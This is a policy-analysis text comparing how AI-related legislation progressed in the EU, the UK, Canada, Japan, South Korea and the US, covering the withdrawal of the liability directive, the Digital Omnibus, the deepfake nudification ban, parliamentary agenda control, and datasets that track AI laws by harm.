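The Commission answered Parliament's request on liability in September 2022, nearly two years after receiving it, by proposing the AI Liability Directive. Parliament had wanted operators of high-risk systems to pay for harm even if they had taken proper care. The Commission kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. The directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. This would have helped, for example, a rejected job applicant who could not see how the hiring software worked.

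In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". That same week, the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris. The Commission denied giving in to American pressure, and its stated reason was plausible, since many governments had shown little interest in the directive. But Parliament's rapporteur, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, wanted to continue, and neither Parliament nor the Council had voted on it.

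The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the Commission may withdraw a proposal before the Council has acted on it, if it can justify doing so. This makes the Commission a stronger gatekeeper than an American committee chair, because House members can sign a discharge petition or reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, while members of the European Parliament can only send the Commission another request.

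A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination, so victims of biased systems probably lost the most from the withdrawal.

### Reopening the AI Act

The Commission can also reopen a law that Parliament and the Council have already settled. On 19 November 2025 it published the Digital Omnibus, a package that included a proposal to amend the AI Act before most of its high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) came without a separate impact assessment. The Commission argued that the changes were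 technical, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. Business groups had asked for more time on the high-risk rules, while campaign groups saw no need for a delay and warned against reopening the act at all.

The proposal went to the same two committees as the original act but moved much faster.

| Step | AI Act | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
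| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Council's position | 6 December 2022 | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament's position (for, against, abstaining) | 14 June 2023 (499, 28, 93) | 26 March 2026 (569, 45, 23) |
| Deal between negotiators | 8 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's final vote | 13 March 2024 (523, 46, 49) | 16 June 2026 (423, 57, 174) |
| Council's final approval | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
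| In force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |

The August deadline accounts for much of the speed. The two sides treated the proposal "with utmost priority" because of it, according to the Council of the EU's statement on the final approval, *Artificial Intelligence*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated the AI proposal from the rest of the package to pass it in time. The companion proposal on data had no such deadline, and the governments did not agree their position on it until 21 October 2026, according to Rudl's (2026) *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The data proposal would also loosen privacy rules and is more contentious, so the comparison is imperfect.

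The proposal moved quickly, but Parliament and the Council still changed its content. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports 226 pages of comments and amendments from governments by February. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to apply once standards were available, or by set dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council made those latest dates the fixed start dates. The Commission also wanted to end companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, a change it estimated would produce just over half of the package's savings of up to €429.5 million a year. The final law keeps a weaker version of that duty.

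Parliament wanted to move AI rules for products such as medical devices and toys into the separate laws on those products. The Greens objected that this would replace one standard with a dozen. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this dispute delayed an agreement expected in April. The negotiators eventually exempted only machinery from direct application of the act, with safeguards.

The delay mostly affects rules against algorithmic discrimination. The duties for hiring, lending and other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year late. White & Case note that the postponement applies only to the act's chapter on high-risk systems, so the duties for frontier models kept their original schedule. But the amendment also lets companies use sensitive personal data in more circumstances to find and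 correct bias, which could help the people the delayed duties are meant to protect.

Some critics wanted bigger changes. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU has only gained time. If the standards are late again, the Commission can propose another delay, and companies that expect one have less reason to prepare.

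### How the nudification ban got into the bill

The Commission's proposal was not about deepfakes. In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Within days people were using it to digitally undress real women and girls in photographs. The Paris research group AI Forensics estimated that users made at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Eunews cited an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate of 3 million images, about 20,000 of them showing children. The two estimates cover different periods and are probably based on different definitions.

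In mid-January, 57 members of Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, first asked the Commission to ban such apps under the AI Act, according to CADE's *EU lawmakers urge ban on AI nudification apps after Grok controversy*. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak led the initiative. The Commission was supposed to review the act's list of banned uses every year, but it had missed the first deadline, in August 2025, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

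Because the AI Act was already open for amendment, supporters of a ban on sexual deepfakes didn't need to wait for the Commission. Spain proposed one to the other governments in January, according to La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), and France submitted a similar text. In written comments from late February, collected in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Finland opposed adding new bans because they would push adoption closer to August. Ireland, Slovenia and Belgium supported the idea, though Belgium did not want it to delay the rest of the bill.

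The governments added the ban on sexual deepfakes to their draft position at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole bill without it (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*). France, Spain and Germany have about 45% of the EU's population, but blocking a law takes at least four governments, so they needed the support of a fourth country, even one like Slovakia with only about 1% of the population.

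The threat worked partly because time was short. If the bill failed, the high-risk duties would start in August without the standards companies needed, and most governments badly wanted to avoid that. France and Germany may have been bluffing, since they too wanted the delay and had called for it the previous November. But to find out, Finland and the other doubters would have had to risk losing the postponement over a ban that hardly anyone opposed in principle.

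Parliament's rapporteurs on the bill, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari and the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, had left a ban on AI nudification apps out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*. On 11 March, a day after reports of the change in the Council, centre-right and centre-left members agreed to include one. The Commission confirmed the same day that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems that could make nudified images, although it had called the images themselves illegal. A week later, the committees approved the bill with the ban by 101 votes to 9.

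Several politicians have claimed credit for the ban on AI nudifiers. Spain's government says it proposed the ban. The Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* attributes Parliament's version to a Green amendment, and Van Sparrentak says her side "had to push hard against Conservatives". *Renew delivers nudification ban and simplified AI Rules* (Petre, 2026) credits the liberal Renew group. The claims are mostly compatible, because Spain and France proposed the ban in the Council while the Greens pressed for it in Parliament. The Commission contributed an open bill and admitted that the law had a gap.

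The ban's wording changed a great deal before it became law. The text quoted in Stieffatre's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act* covered systems "intended to" produce sexual images without consent. That wording might not have covered Grok, a general assistant that people misused. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also covers a system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its use. Users break the law only if they intend to make the images. The ban does not apply to cartoons, or to realistic images that the person depicted has agreed to.

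The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after Grok's new feature appeared, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Employers using biased hiring software have another year before the act's duties apply to them.

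## The UK and other parliaments: government control of the timetable

Four governments had to threaten the EU's whole package of AI amendments to get a ban on nudification apps into it. British ministers rarely need such threats because they control nearly all the debating time in the House of Commons and usually have a majority there. They can write a ban into any suitable bill and expect MPs to pass it. Anyone else with an AI proposal has to persuade ministers or use the little time that ministers don't control.

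### Who decides what the Commons debates

Standing Order 14 of the House of Commons, as published by UK Parliament, gives government business precedence at every sitting, with some exceptions. These include days for opposition parties, time for backbench debates, and thirteen Fridays a session for private members' bills, which come from MPs or peers who aren't ministers. Opposition and backbench debates usually end in a vote on a motion, which can embarrass ministers but can't change the law. The Leader of the House, a minister, announces each Thursday what MPs will discuss over the next week or two, according to a House of Commons guide to procedure (2017).

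Ministers also influence how long a bill takes. After second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles, MPs usually approve a programme motion that fixes the time for the remaining stages. A simple majority can therefore end a debate that opponents want to prolong.

Herbert Döring, a German political scientist, compared this system with seventeen others in Western Europe in *Time as a Scarce Resource*, a chapter in a 1995 volume by Döring, Strøm and colleagues. He asked seven questions about each parliament:

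- Who sets the agenda of the full chamber?
- Can only the government propose spending?
- Does the full chamber's vote on a bill's principles bind the committee that examines it afterwards?
- Can committees rewrite government bills?
- Who controls the timetable in committee?
- Who can cut short the final debate?
- How soon does an unfinished bill lapse?

Döring ranked parliaments by how much control the government has over the agenda. The UK and Ireland are at one end of his scale, where the government alone sets the agenda, and the Netherlands is at the other, where the chamber sets it. In Germany the party groups, including those in opposition, negotiate the schedule. Döring argued that strong government control makes contentious laws easier to pass but leads to fewer laws, because ministers save scarce time for the bills they care about.

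His measures describe the rules of the early 1990s. The British rules protect ministers only while they have a majority. In 2019 they didn't have one on Brexit, and MPs twice set aside Standing Order 14 and passed laws to delay Brexit against the government's wishes.

A government with a secure majority is stronger than most of the agenda setters in the earlier examples, because nobody else can easily get a rival proposal to a vote and its own MPs seldom vote down its bills.

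### Thirteen Fridays

The Commons set aside ten Fridays for private members' bills in 1963 (UK Parliament, 2022). It now sets aside thirteen, or about 65 hours a session (Hansard Society, *Why are Private Members' Bills debated on a Friday?*, 2022). The allowance is per session and ministers decide when a session ends, so a long session spreads the Fridays more thinly unless MPs agree to add some.

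MPs who want a share of this time enter a ballot at the start of each session. Clerks draw twenty names, and the first seven can normally count on a full debate. Other MPs can introduce bills, but ballot bills take priority. If opponents are still talking when business ends at 2.30 p.m., the bill loses its place. Supporters can force a vote only if at least 100 MPs vote to close the debate, and many MPs are in their constituencies that day. Once time has run out, a single MP can stop an undebated bill by calling out "object".

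Ministers can also block a private member's bill that would create significant new public spending, because such a bill needs a money resolution and only a minister can move one. Sponsors therefore often negotiate with the government before the debate. Josh MacAlister, a Labour MP with a high place in the 2024 ballot, wanted binding rules on children's use of phones and on the use of their data. By the time MPs debated his bill in March 2025, he had reduced it mainly to official guidance and reports to win ministers' support.

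### Amendments and the House of Lords

A quicker way to change the law is to amend a government bill, which already has time set aside for it. The amendment must be within the bill's scope, the subjects it covers, so ministers can draft a narrow bill to keep a subject out. In the Commons, the Speaker or the committee chair applies the scope rule on the advice of clerks. The Speaker also chooses which amendments MPs debate when a bill returns from committee.

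In the Lords, amendments must also be relevant, but no one selects among them and there is no programme motion. No party has a majority there. A peer can usually get a relevant AI amendment debated and, with enough support, passed. The bill then moves between the two houses until they agree on a text.

When the two houses disagree, the Commons normally gets its way. Under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, MPs can pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay of about a year, though governments have seldom needed to do so. By convention, peers don't vote down bills promised in the governing party's manifesto. If a Lords amendment would cost public money, the Commons can reject it by claiming financial privilege, its claim to the final word on tax and spending. Peers by convention then don't insist on the same amendment, though they can propose a different one.

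### The AI bill that ministers promised in 2024

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans, included a pledge to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". BusinessCloud noted that the pledge did not include a bill. Ministers planned to publish one but delayed it, reportedly in part to align with the Trump administration. In June 2025 they were discussing a broader bill for the next session that would also cover copyright.

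That session did not begin until 13 May 2026, nearly two years after the first. The speech, published as the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), began with threats to energy, defence and economic security. Osborne Clarke counted 37 planned bills. The Prime Minister's Office explains them in a separate document, also titled *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), which starts with nationalising the steel industry and building a northern railway. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* called the lack of an AI bill conspicuous.

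When a government bill fails to appear in Britain, the reason is almost always that the government chose not to introduce it or that ministers disagree, whereas in the United States a chair, a majority leader or an objecting senator can stall a bill. *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (Westminster Brief, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a minister answered a question in the Lords about AI legislation by pointing to a forthcoming bill on regulation and growth. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October ministers were struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address.

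They turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. It updates the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Ministers introduced it in November 2025. MPs agreed to carry it over into the next session, and it returned on 14 May 2026, the day after the King's Speech, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

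On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the government couldn't rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their systems. His written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), proposed using the cyber bill to protect essential services. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) added that ministers would consider loss-of-control risk and the reporting of near misses.

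A week later the government tabled an amendment meant to help ministers understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation is rules that ministers make under an existing act. Parliament can reject these rules but normally can't amend them, so this approach leaves much of the content to ministers.

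According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to run tests, with penalties for those that refuse. It would treat a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. The scope rule probably explains this indirect approach. A bill about the security of essential services can cover an AI model that runs in a power company, but it would be hard to stretch to biased hiring software.

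Smith, who opposes the clause, complained that ministers had tabled it at the last substantive stage for amendments and that Parliament would have only one real day to examine it. Her objection to the timing is reasonable even if the powers are needed, because a new bill would have had a second reading and a committee stage first. She also worries that companies will hold back new models from Britain, citing a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases there compared with the United States. The figure for the EU, which has a much broader AI law, was 11%, so some of the British delay may have causes other than regulation.

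MPs considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and it was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

A committee of MPs wanted much more. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a dangerous system. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party. Unlike a committee of the US Congress, it can't write a bill and send it to the floor. It can publish recommendations, and ministers are expected to reply.

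On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plans in response, which are to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek an international agreement that he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He promised to pass the cyber bill but announced no AI bill. Two days later, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the government would seek common international standards before introducing dedicated legislation at home.

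### Lord Holmes's bill

Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own AI bill in November 2023, under the previous government. It would have set up an AI Authority to keep regulators in different sectors aligned and look for gaps in the rules, according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*. It also contained duties to label AI products and disclose training data, and principles that included one against unlawful discrimination. It included no specific chatbot or deepfake offences and addressed catastrophic risk only through general safety principles.

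| Stage in the Lords | First bill | Second bill |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 22 November 2023 | 4 March 2025 |
| Second reading | 22 March 2024 | None |
| Third reading | 10 May 2024 | None |

Peers skipped the committee stage of the first Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which they can do when nobody has tabled an amendment. Less than two weeks after the Lords passed it, Rishi Sunak called a general election, and the bill died without a debate in the Commons. Even with more time, it would have needed an MP to sponsor it, a place behind the ballot bills in the queue for Friday debates, and probably a money resolution for the new authority it proposed. The dates come from Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*.

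Whittaker notes in *AI Regulations for the UK?* that the 2025 version of Holmes's bill had the same text as the earlier one, and that few private members' bills from the Lords become law. The 2025 bill got no further than its first reading, according to Westminster Brief. Ministers could carry the cyber bill into the next session, but Holmes's bill lapsed when the session ended. On 4 June 2026, in a debate in the Lords' Grand Committee, which doesn't hold votes, he again asked for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

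The official purpose of his bill, the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023), was "to make provision for the regulation of Artificial Intelligence". A title that broad would have let peers propose amendments on almost any AI harm, which gives ministers a reason to prefer narrow bills.

### Copyright and the Data (Use and Access) Bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill, which ministers introduced in the Lords in October 2024, shows how much trouble peers can cause when a bill's scope is wide. It covered many uses of data, including digital identity and data protection. At the time, the government was consulting on a plan to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords as an independent, wanted developers to disclose which works they had trained on.

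The Lords added her proposals in January 2025, and the government's majority in a Commons committee removed them. On 12 May peers voted 272 to 125 for a new version requiring ministers to make rules on disclosure. Two days later MPs rejected it by 297 to 168. The Commons cited financial privilege because enforcing the rules would have cost money.

Because the Commons cited financial privilege, its formal reason did not have to address whether disclosure was a bad idea. Ministers' argument on the merits was that Parliament should wait for the results of the consultation. Kidron rewrote the amendment to get round the financial privilege objection, and on 19 May the Lords backed her by 287 to 118, a larger majority than before. Peers voted for further versions on 2 and 4 June. MPs rejected each version, and on 11 June the Lords let the bill pass. It became law on 19 June.

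Peers had more formal power over this bill than usual, because the Parliament Acts let the government override the Lords only on bills that start in the Commons. If they had held out, the government would have had to begin again with a new bill. They still gave way, probably because they are unelected and most of them don't think they should defeat the Commons indefinitely. The bill also contained things they wanted, including a new offence on deepfakes.

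Kidron and her allies won a requirement that ministers publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months, though not the disclosure rule she wanted. The dispute also put the subject in front of MPs several times in a month, which no private member's bill could have done.

The same act loosened the rules on automated decisions. Data protection law had largely barred companies and public bodies from making important decisions about people by software alone. The act allows more such decisions, though people must be able to contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain where the software uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Critics feared that biased systems would become more common. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a private member's bill that would have required public bodies to assess the effects of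 their algorithms, but it did not become law.

### Abuse images and deepfakes

Measures against sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material have passed much more easily because ministers of both main parties wanted to act and nearly always had a crime or internet bill available.

The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share intimate deepfakes without consent. In April 2024 the Conservative government announced that it would also ban making them, through an amendment to its Criminal Justice Bill. The bill fell when Sunak called the election, so even a measure with strong ministerial support can fail if the bill containing it runs out of time.

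Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer, then brought forward a private member's bill on the subject. The Labour government didn't adopt it but agreed to legislate, and added an offence to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The main disagreement was over intent. Ministers first wanted prosecutors to have to prove why a person had made the image, while Owen wanted the offence to depend on consent alone. The government gave way after peers pressed the point. Owen's bill never became law, but it probably influenced the wording of the Data (Use and Access) Act.

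Ministers choose when many provisions take effect, so an offence can be passed without yet applying. The offence of creating such images had been on the statute book for six months when the Grok scandal broke around the new year of 2026, but it did not yet apply. The government brought it into force in February.

The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, created an offence of possessing, making or distributing AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material, with up to five years in prison. In November 2025 ministers added a scheme allowing approved organisations to test whether AI models can generate such images, since this testing would otherwise risk breaking the law. After the scandal ministers said they would use the bill to ban nudification tools, and in February 2026 they promised to bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content.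 The bill had become the Crime and Policing Act 2026 by late May.

Adding to a bill in this way is fast, but the additions get less scrutiny. The Commons committee that examined the bill in spring 2025 could not question measures that ministers proposed months later. Few MPs object when the subject is child abuse, but Smith's complaint about the cyber bill was about the same method.

| Harm | Main route in the UK | Position in early December 2026 |
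|---|---|---|
| Intimate-image deepfakes and child abuse material | Clauses and amendments in government bills | Offences in force or enacted |
| Chatbots and minors | Amendment that ministers promised for a crime bill | Focus on illegal content; no general chatbot law |
| Catastrophic risk | Government AI bill promised in 2024; amendment to the cyber bill | No AI bill; cyber bill still before Parliament |
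| Algorithmic discrimination | Private members' bills in the Lords | No new law; looser limits on automated decisions |

Military AI and the energy costs of data centres hardly featured in any of these bills. The cyber bill covers data centres, but only their security.

### Canada, Japan and South Korea

In Canada the government also controls most of the Commons timetable, but Justin Trudeau's Liberals had only a minority of seats, so opposition members could outvote them in committee. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. The AI act would have made companies reduce the risk of biased results and of physical, psychological or economic harm from "high-impact" systems. It would also have made it a crime to release a system knowing it was likely to cause serious harm. It would not have applied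 to products controlled by the defence and intelligence agencies.

Critics said the text left too much for ministers to define later. The government proposed extensive changes in late 2023, including duties for general-purpose models, but the committee got stuck on the privacy half of the bill. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the governor general prorogued Parliament at his request, ending the session. Prorogation normally kills unfinished government bills. According to the annotated standing orders of the House of Commons of Canada, private members' business from the Commons continues in the next session. An AI bill from a backbencher would therefore have survived the prorogation, but the general election that April would have ended it anyway.

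Japan's cabinet approved a bill to promote AI research and use on 28 February 2025. The lower house passed it on 24 April, and the upper house gave final approval on 28 May. The cabinet decides which bills to send to the Diet, Japan's parliament, but it doesn't control the timetable there, which party representatives negotiate on each house's steering committee. Shigeru Ishiba's coalition had lost its lower-house majority the previous autumn, so it needed opposition votes.

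The act mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as dangers of improper use. It lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance, but it imposes no fines. It contains no detailed rules on hiring software, chatbots for children or catastrophic risk. Few people have a reason to block a law that requires so little of companies, and under the earlier model we would expect a similar law from a proposer who needs other parties' votes.

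South Korea's AI Basic Act came out of a committee rather than a ministry. Members of the National Assembly and the government had put forward 19 AI bills, and the science and technology committee merged them into a single text in November 2024. The opposition Democratic Party held the committee chair and a majority of the Assembly. On 14 December the Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol over his declaration of martial law. Twelve days later it passed the AI act by 260 votes to 1. The upheaval didn't stop the act because the committee had finished its work before the crisis began and both main parties had sponsored bills that went into the merged text.

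The merged law is broad. Companies must manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, loans, health care and energy supply. They must label AI-generated content, including deepfakes, and developers of models above a computing threshold must assess and reduce safety risks. The act excludes AI used solely for defence or national security. It took effect on 22 January 2026. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

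## Which AI harms reach a vote, and how far procedure explains it

The unit a dataset counts can change which harm seems to get the most attention. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) counts each act once, so South Korea's AI Basic Act would be a single entry, although it has rules on hiring software, deepfakes and the most powerful models. The US defence act for fiscal 2026 has 37 sections on AI, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*, so a dataset that divides large acts into sections would count it 37 times.

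### What the datasets count

The most detailed dataset is AGORA, which researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities launched in 2024. As Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, they collect laws, proposals and standards that deal directly with AI, and split large packages into sections. One person reads each document and decides which of 77 labels apply, such as "bias" or "transportation", and a second person checks the result. When two pairs of people labelled the same 21 documents, the pairs agreed well on most labels and poorly on a few.

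AGORA omits laws that predate modern machine learning, even if they apply to AI. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in hiring whether or not an employer uses software, is therefore missing. Some harms need a new law less than others, and AGORA can't show which.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used a language model to sort AGORA's documents by type of risk. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The current version, its *MIT AI Governance Map*, covers more than 1,000 documents as they stood on 23 March 2026.

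The documents most often deal with security weaknesses in AI systems, failures of governance, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency. They least often deal with the welfare of AI systems, risks from many AI agents interacting, the devaluing of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to mark a risk as covered whenever a document uses governance language, so the high rank of "governance failure" is doubtful. Most of the documents are also US federal. Environmental harm ranks near the bottom, yet *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that American states enacted 28 laws on data centres in the first half of 2026.

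The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that 43% of the documents that would be legally binding had taken effect as law and 46% were defunct. The 43% is not a success rate for bills, because AGORA omits some failed bills and counts each AI section of a defence act as a separate success. By comparison, only 9.5% of state bills on companies' use of AI passed in 2025.

Sorting documents by harm also takes more judgment than the categories suggest. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) chose 20 documents as examples of safety policy and measured how closely the wording of each matched several policy aims. On average, the documents scored slightly higher on national security (54.7 out of 100) than on safety (53.3). The method detects what a clause is about but not its legal effect, so a clause exempting the military from a rule could score the same as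 one restricting the military.

Bills, hearings and laws also measure different things. An introduced bill shows that at least one member cared about a subject, or wanted voters to think so. A hearing shows that a committee chair was willing to spend time on it. Only a law shows that everyone with a veto accepted the text. Carvão and colleagues cite a study of 204 AI bills introduced in Congress from 2021 to 2024. H.R. 8094, which would make developers of large models publish transparency reports, is typical of such bills. According to AI Law Wiki's *News April 2026* (2026), the House had referred it to committee and scheduled nothing more.

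### What Congress enacted and what it heard

AGORA contains 147 AI documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, 111 of them came from defence authorisation acts. The other 36 came from 19 laws, some of them mainly about subjects such as energy conservation or airports. In total, the 147 documents came from about two dozen acts.

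The second part of the same analysis, *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, finds that most of the documents order studies and assessments, pay for research or training, or bring officials and companies together. Very few set requirements that an AI system has to meet. About twice as many deal with a feature that makes AI risky, such as poor security, as deal with an actual harm. The period it covers ends two months before Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so the analysis misses the clearest case of Congress putting duties on companies over an AI harm.

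Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the defence bill, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Even specialists can miss AI provisions in a defence act. Tikhonovsky, in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*, wrote that the act for fiscal 2025 contained the first, and probably the only, AI provisions of the 2023–24 Congress. But the same Congress had already passed the previous year's act, which includes a trial of AI for planning aerial refuelling.

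The number of witnesses who testified to Congress about AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, according to *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index. Industry supplied 37% of the 2025 witnesses, more than any other group, and universities supplied 15%.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three were on general rules for AI, and the other three covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. None was specifically about hiring or lending. Leach sorted 15 hours of testimony into themes and found that senators often repeated three ideas from industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies need light rules to beat China. She counts ten industry witnesses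 but gives the total number of witnesses as 16 in one place and 21 in another, so industry's share was between 48% and 63%.

Leach argues that senators did not consider limits on AI development because they believed that development was inevitable. She quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Her account fits the hearings, but in 2025 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced their bill on compulsory federal testing. The bill went to a different committee, so the senators who had spent 15 hours on the subject had no control over whether it advanced.

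### What state committees and parliaments talk about

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied the reports of committees that advise US states on AI. At the time, 31 states had set up such committees, and 18 of these had published reports. The researchers checked which of the 24 risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathers more than 700 risks from 65 research documents, each report mentioned. They counted a passing mention the same as a long discussion.

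Unfair discrimination appeared in 61% of the state reports, false or misleading information in 44% and environmental harm in 16%. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 16% according to the table, but 13% according to the text. The table is probably right, since three reports out of 18 would be 16.7%. The same group of risks appeared in 57% of the research documents. The widest gap was over AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which appeared in 48% of the research documents and none of the state reports.

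Lawmakers' advisers raised discrimination far more often than catastrophic risk, but state legislation has followed roughly the opposite pattern. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, the year Colorado's legislature greatly narrowed its own act. California, New York and Illinois, meanwhile, now have laws on catastrophic risk. The comparison is limited because New York had no report among the 18, and California's dates from 2023, before most of the events that made catastrophic risk a political subject.

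Legislators outside the United States are also talking about AI more. Across 75 countries, mentions of AI in legislative proceedings rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. But discussion of AI and work took up less than 1% of parliamentary speeches even in 2026, according to *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), which used language models to search about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026.

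When speakers proposed a response, 55% of the time it was investment or help with adopting AI. Regulation or restriction made up 22%, training 21% and compensation for workers 2%. Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favour adoption, even after the researchers allowed for ideology, country and year. If that pattern holds for subjects other than work, the parties that control the timetable in parliaments such as Britain's are also less inclined to regulate than the opposition. Labour promised binding rules on powerful models just before it won office and has not introduced them.

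### How far each harm got

The table shows the furthest stage each harm had reached in four systems by early December 2026 and, where no lasting law resulted, what stopped it.

| Harm | US Congress | US states | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-image deepfakes and child abuse material | Law, 2025; a bill to let victims sue passed the Senate in 2024 and died in the House without a vote | Laws in states run by either party | Law; ban on nudification apps in force since December 2026 | Law; offences in force or enacted |
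| Chatbots and minors | House committee approved a children's online safety bill in 2026; the chambers disagreed on terms | Laws in two states in 2025 and 14 more laws by July 2026 | A few general rules in the AI Act; Parliament could only ask for an age limit | Ministers promised duties on illegal content; no general chatbot law |
| Algorithmic discrimination | House committee approved rules inside a privacy bill in 2022; the Speaker objected and no floor vote followed | Law in Colorado, 2024, cut back in 2026; Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill | Law, 2024; main duties delayed to December 2027 | Lords passed a general AI bill in 2024; it died when the Prime Minister called an election |
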